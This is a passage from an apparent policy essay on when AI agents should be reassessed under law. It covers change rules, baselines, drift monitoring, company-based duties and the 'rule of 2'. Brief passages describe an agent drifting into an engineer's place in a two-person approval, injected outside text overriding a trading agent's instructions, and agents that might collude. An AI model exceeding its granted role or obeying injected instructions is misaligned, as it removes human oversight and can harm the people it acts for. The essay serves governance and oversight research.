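| Does it track harm? | Roughly, for the most severe harms, but less well as small models improve | Better for severe harms, but it still misses biased or faulty tools |
| Can anyone observe it before harm occurs? | Yes, even before training starts | Partly, because testers can fail to draw an ability out |
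| Is it hard to evade? | No, because of distillation and computation at use | Fairly, if the developer doesn't run the tests alone |
| Does it stay valid over time? | No, a fixed figure ages within a few years | Only until somebody adds a tool or finds a better scaffold |
| Does it point to someone able to act? | Yes, the model's developer | Usually, but not if a customer's scaffold supplies the ability |

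Capability is the best of the properties compared here for deciding who should guard against catastrophic misuse, but nearly useless for deciding who should check a hiring tool. For re-checking, direct tests work better than compute, as long as the testers examine the whole system. Repeating the original test on Tablan and colleagues' bank agent with its memory attached would have shown the agent's improvement immediately, whether or not anyone called it learning.

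## Can a rule key on change or combine several triggers?

Somebody has to repeat a direct test to see how an agent has changed, so a law that relies on such tests must specify when to repeat them. It could require a new assessment after any material change in a system's behaviour, permissions or risks, whatever caused it. The EU's test for substantial modification and the FDA's change control plans already do part of this, but neither covers an ordinary office agent.

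### How a change rule would work

The rule would have four parts:

1. The maker records a baseline, which describes how the system performed in tests and what it may do.
2. The maker, or preferably a regulator, sets limits on how far the system may move from that baseline.
3. Somebody monitors the system while it is in use.
4. If the system crosses a limit, it needs a new assessment of whatever the change affects.

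*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) presents a prototype of the baseline. It lists an agent's tools, permissions, memory, approval steps and logs, much as software makers list a program's components. The researchers filled it in for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. A program that compared the old and new records identified the type of every change. The test was fairly easy because the researchers wrote each change into the record themselves. If a manager raised the office agent's spending limit and nobody updated the record, the program would miss the change.

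Schnurr sorts changes into four layers, which could serve as a checklist for the baseline. These are examples for the office agent:

- **Model:** the maker retrains the model on new data.
- **System:** the maker connects the agent to a bank account.
- **Safeguards:** the maker loosens a filter that blocks payments to unknown suppliers.
- **Organisation:** the manager who approved large orders leaves, and nobody takes over the job.

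The last change leaves the software exactly as it was, so a baseline that described only the software would miss it.

To set limits, a maker has to turn measurements into decisions. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a function that sorts a system into one of a few levels:

level at time *t* = *L*(*m*₁(*t*), *m*₂(*t*), …, *m*ₙ(*t*))

Each *m* is a measurement, such as accuracy or the share of mistakes that a human reviewer catches, and *L* is the rule that converts the measurements into a level. In the simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement and the top level starts at 90%. A fall from 95% to 91% changes nothing, but a fall to 89% moves the system down a level and prompts a review.

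A sharp threshold makes it clear when a duty applies, but a score can cross it by chance, as with the FDA's intensive-care alarm. A sensible rule would therefore require a second test before anyone had to act.

Ferrario and Hatherley would also tell users about some changes within a level. A doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic tool may misjudge it after an update, even if the tool has become more accurate. But a doctor can't read a notice about every update, so Ferrario and Hatherley would announce only changes that matter for how a particular group of users relies on the system.

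### Changes that nobody announces

Monitoring is necessary because some changes never appear in a release note. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases as accumulated drift, in which an agent's behaviour moved away from its role or from what its user currently wanted. In some cases, a permission the user had granted for one purpose gradually extended to others. One agent took over an engineer's place in a process that required a second person, so the engineer's approval still counted even though the engineer was no longer making the decision. A log of permission changes would not reveal a case like this.

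A rule could also respond before anyone completes a new assessment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent whose model, tools and passwords stay the same, but monitoring suggests that text from outside sources has begun to override its instructions. The agent automatically loses the power to trade, without anyone first having to establish what went wrong inside the model. It may still analyse securities and propose orders of up to $1,000 for somebody else to carry out. This is a worked scenario, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often false alarms would stop an agent that was working properly.

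### Testing the paths a system may take

A single baseline does not suit a learning system whose copies diverge, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test both a system's state at release and the paths it may take afterward.

In the proposed sandbox, many copies of an agent would work through long series of sessions. Evaluators would write some of the inputs, including hostile ones, and simulated users would supply others. Some copies would choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch learning off and test what each copy could do and how it tended to behave. For the office agent, this might mean 300 copies, each spending six simulated months with different suppliers, staff and fraudsters.

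The results would show how often ordinary use leads to trouble and how easily an attacker could cause it. Evaluators could also use them to train a monitor that examines a deployed copy and forecasts its later behaviour. If the forecast were bad, the maker could pause the copy's learning or restore an earlier state before any harm occurred.

If all 300 copies behaved well, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies would go wrong, provided that the simulated customers resembled real ones. With 50,000 customers, nearly 500 copies could still go wrong.

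Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. One is that tiny differences between copies may grow quickly, as they do in weather systems. A difference that doubled every session would be about a thousand times larger after ten sessions. The other is that copies may settle into distinct patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. An office agent that once noted "the manager dislikes questions" might stop asking them and never learn that the note was wrong. Evaluators can show that either problem exists by testing a few copies, but they cannot rule it out, however many tests succeed.

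No one yet knows whether real systems behave this way. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest starting with the memory features already on the market, and designing systems that are easier to forecast, for example by limiting how much experience a copy can accumulate. They leave the question of how to make developers do this to future work.

### Six months with the office agent

The following example compares a change rule with the four single triggers. The office agent's maker first sells it without a memory, and testers find that it completes 60% of a fixed set of office tasks. They repeat the test every month. All the scores are invented, and the triggers work as follows:

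- **Learning** applies when a system gains a memory or starts to update its own weights, but not when its maker releases a new version.
- **Autonomy** applies when the agent becomes able to spend more than €1,000 without approval.
- **Generality** applies when a modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute.
- **Capability** applies when the model's total training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The model starts at 5 × 10²⁴, and the later update adds 10²³.
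- **The change rule** applies when the test score moves more than 10 points from the last assessed score, when the agent carries out more than 2% of the test requests it should refuse, or when it gains a new power to spend money without approval.

| Change | Learning | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1: the maker adds a memory | Yes | No | No | No | Not until month 2, when the score reaches 72% |
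| Month 3: the firm lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without approval | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, immediately |
| Month 4: the maker allows ten times the computation per task, and the score rises to 85% | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Month 6: the maker releases updated weights, and the score rises to 86% | No | No | No | No | No |

The answers depend heavily on the definitions. If learning meant only changes to weights, the memory would not count as learning. A capability trigger that used direct tests would probably catch the improvement in month 4, but the law would still have to give someone a reason to run the test that month.

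The weight update is the only change to the model itself, and it does not trigger an assessment. That seems right if the agent behaves almost exactly as before. If the update had made the agent carry out 4% of the requests it should refuse, the change rule would have required an assessment even though the agent's task score had barely moved.

A change rule covers only the abilities that testers measure. With ten times the computation, the agent might become able to find security flaws in the firm's software, and a test of office tasks would not reveal this. The rule also needs a baseline assessment for comparison. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have none, because the AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A legislature would therefore need some other trigger to decide which agents must have a baseline assessment.

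### Duties on companies

One candidate trigger is the developer's size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies instead of models or uses. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

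Such a company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. Between reports, it would also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase a system's capabilities substantially or add a serious risk. Nobody would have to decide whether a retrained model with a new scaffold was a "new" model. The rules could also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as poor protection against employees sabotaging safety systems.

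Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. A change rule has the same problem. If the office agent's maker had to provide a new assessment whenever it noticed a large improvement, it would be better off not noticing. The law would therefore have to require the monthly tests themselves, not just a response to their results.

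Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a company splits its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, courts already know how to treat related companies as one. They have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly object that the laws in California and New York may miss highly capable agents from smaller firms. The office agent's maker would almost certainly be exempt, though the company that supplies its model might not be.

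Lawmakers have taken up parts of this approach. Three states have laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers, according to the American policy group ARI (2026). ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't plan for an unpublished trigger. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it.

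### Duties on systems, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues want duties at several levels, because a company-wide rule does little about models that anyone can download. If a product is far more capable than the model inside it, as a coding assistant might be, they would ask its maker to share responsibility for severe risks. Finding the few such products among thousands would be hard.

Duties could also depend on what agents are allowed to do and how they interact. Goemans and colleagues suggest access limits, a unique identifier for each agent, and standard rules for how agents communicate. They also suggest testing agents in groups, because two agents that are safe separately might collude or misunderstand each other.

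Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run most large models, could check who their customers are, scan for signs of misuse, or look for unusually heavy computation. Goemans and colleagues are cautious about all three. Scanning raises privacy and contract problems, and heavy computation may not be unusual enough to stand out. The office agent's tenfold increase in month 4 would probably look like ordinary business growth. Combining triggers may work better. A cloud company would then inspect particular logs only if a warning about dangerous content coincided with a jump in computation.

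### Duties by use, and a rule with three conditions

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses remains the main alternative. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because they cover many more people. They cite a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs or services. In their reading, a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example is slightly unfair, because by their own description the bill exempted users that count as small businesses under federal rules. A medium-sized firm could still have needed an assessment.

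A legislature can also make oversight depend on several properties at once. Nannini and colleagues describe a "rule of 2" for agents that the Spanish data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent should have human oversight if it combines processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. The office agent does all three if it reads a stranger's email, looks up a colleague's bank details and makes a payment. The firm could comply by removing any one of these abilities or by having a person oversee the agent.

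The idea comes from the programmer Simon Willison's warning about attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent will read. It suits that danger well but would be a poor general trigger. Robodebt worked from the government's own tax records, so it would probably not have met the first condition, and the rule would not have covered it. Requiring several properties together excludes many harmless systems, but it also excludes any harmful system that lacks one of them. If any one property were enough, the law would cover nearly every system.

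### Objections to a change rule

A maker could define its baseline so broadly that nothing ever crosses a limit. The office agent's maker might declare at the start that scores between 40% and 95% are normal and that customers may allow payments of any size. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method yields the right measurements or thresholds, so a regulator couldn't look them up, but it could require evidence for the whole range. A maker that wanted permission for unlimited payments would have to show that the agent was safe with them, so a broad baseline would take more work to justify.

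Small changes can add up to a large one. Measuring changes against a fixed baseline, as in the FDA's plans, solves part of this problem. Schnurr's periodic check would help with the rest, though it would add to the compliance burden. The check has to cover the whole system, because changes in different layers can reinforce each other. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, extra attempts helped an agent more when it also had a memory.

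Pacchiardi and colleagues think it is infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every step of its learning, especially if every customer's copy learns separately. A regulator could test a random sample, but the results would reveal little about one unusual copy. Limits on the learning itself would apply to every copy. For example, the maker could prevent an agent's notes from changing its spending rules, whatever the agent experiences.

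Monitoring those copies could expose employees' and customers' private information. The Spanish authority wants agents' memories separated by user and purpose, kept for strictly limited periods, and designed so that people can have their data erased. Nannini and colleagues observe that privacy law and the AI Act both push makers towards memory that they can limit, inspect and erase. The two aims still conflict in places, since an erased note can't help an investigator explain a failed payment. As a compromise, each copy could run the standard tests locally and send the maker only its scores.

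The cost could fall heavily on small firms and discourage them from updating their products. Cheaper tests would help, and *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they are possible. The researchers wanted to predict the effect of two safety gates that blocked certain actions and let the agent try again. They couldn't decide whether to approve either gate from a log of 7,200 past episodes, because it didn't show what the agent would do after being blocked. They then reran only the blocked episodes from saved points and reached the same decisions as a live test, while making half as many calls to the agent. The experiment used a simple command-line sandbox, and the method works only if the maker has kept the right records.

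Regulators have limited resources too. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. If 10,000 agents each crossed a limit three times a year, each employee would have to do 240 assessments a year, even if nobody did any other work. Makers would therefore have to carry out most assessments themselves, and they would be tempted to be lenient.

Customers may also make changes they can't assess. The firm that let the office agent spend €5,000 can't examine the model, and the maker may never hear about the new limit. Schnurr finds that the AI Act doesn't directly require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A change rule could require the customer to report the change and run tests supplied by the maker, who would remain responsible for designing the tests and explaining the results. The rule would still leave out the developers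 of many tools that agents use because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, those developers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

### What anyone has tried

The legal parts of a change rule have been through more practical use than the technical parts designed for agents.

| Part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on planned changes that a regulator approves in advance | In use for medical devices in the US |
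| New assessment after an unplanned change to high-risk AI | In the AI Act, but the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Safety duties on large frontier developers | Enacted in three US states, by ARI's count |
| Recorded baseline of an agent's permissions | Prototype, with artificial changes to 13 agents |
| Predicting a change from logs and selective reruns | Sandbox experiment |
| Automatic loss of permissions when monitoring finds a problem | Worked scenario |
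| Sandboxes and forecasts for learning systems | Proposal, though narrower tests of memory exist |
| Monitoring by cloud companies | Proposal, with doubts about whether it is legal or practical |
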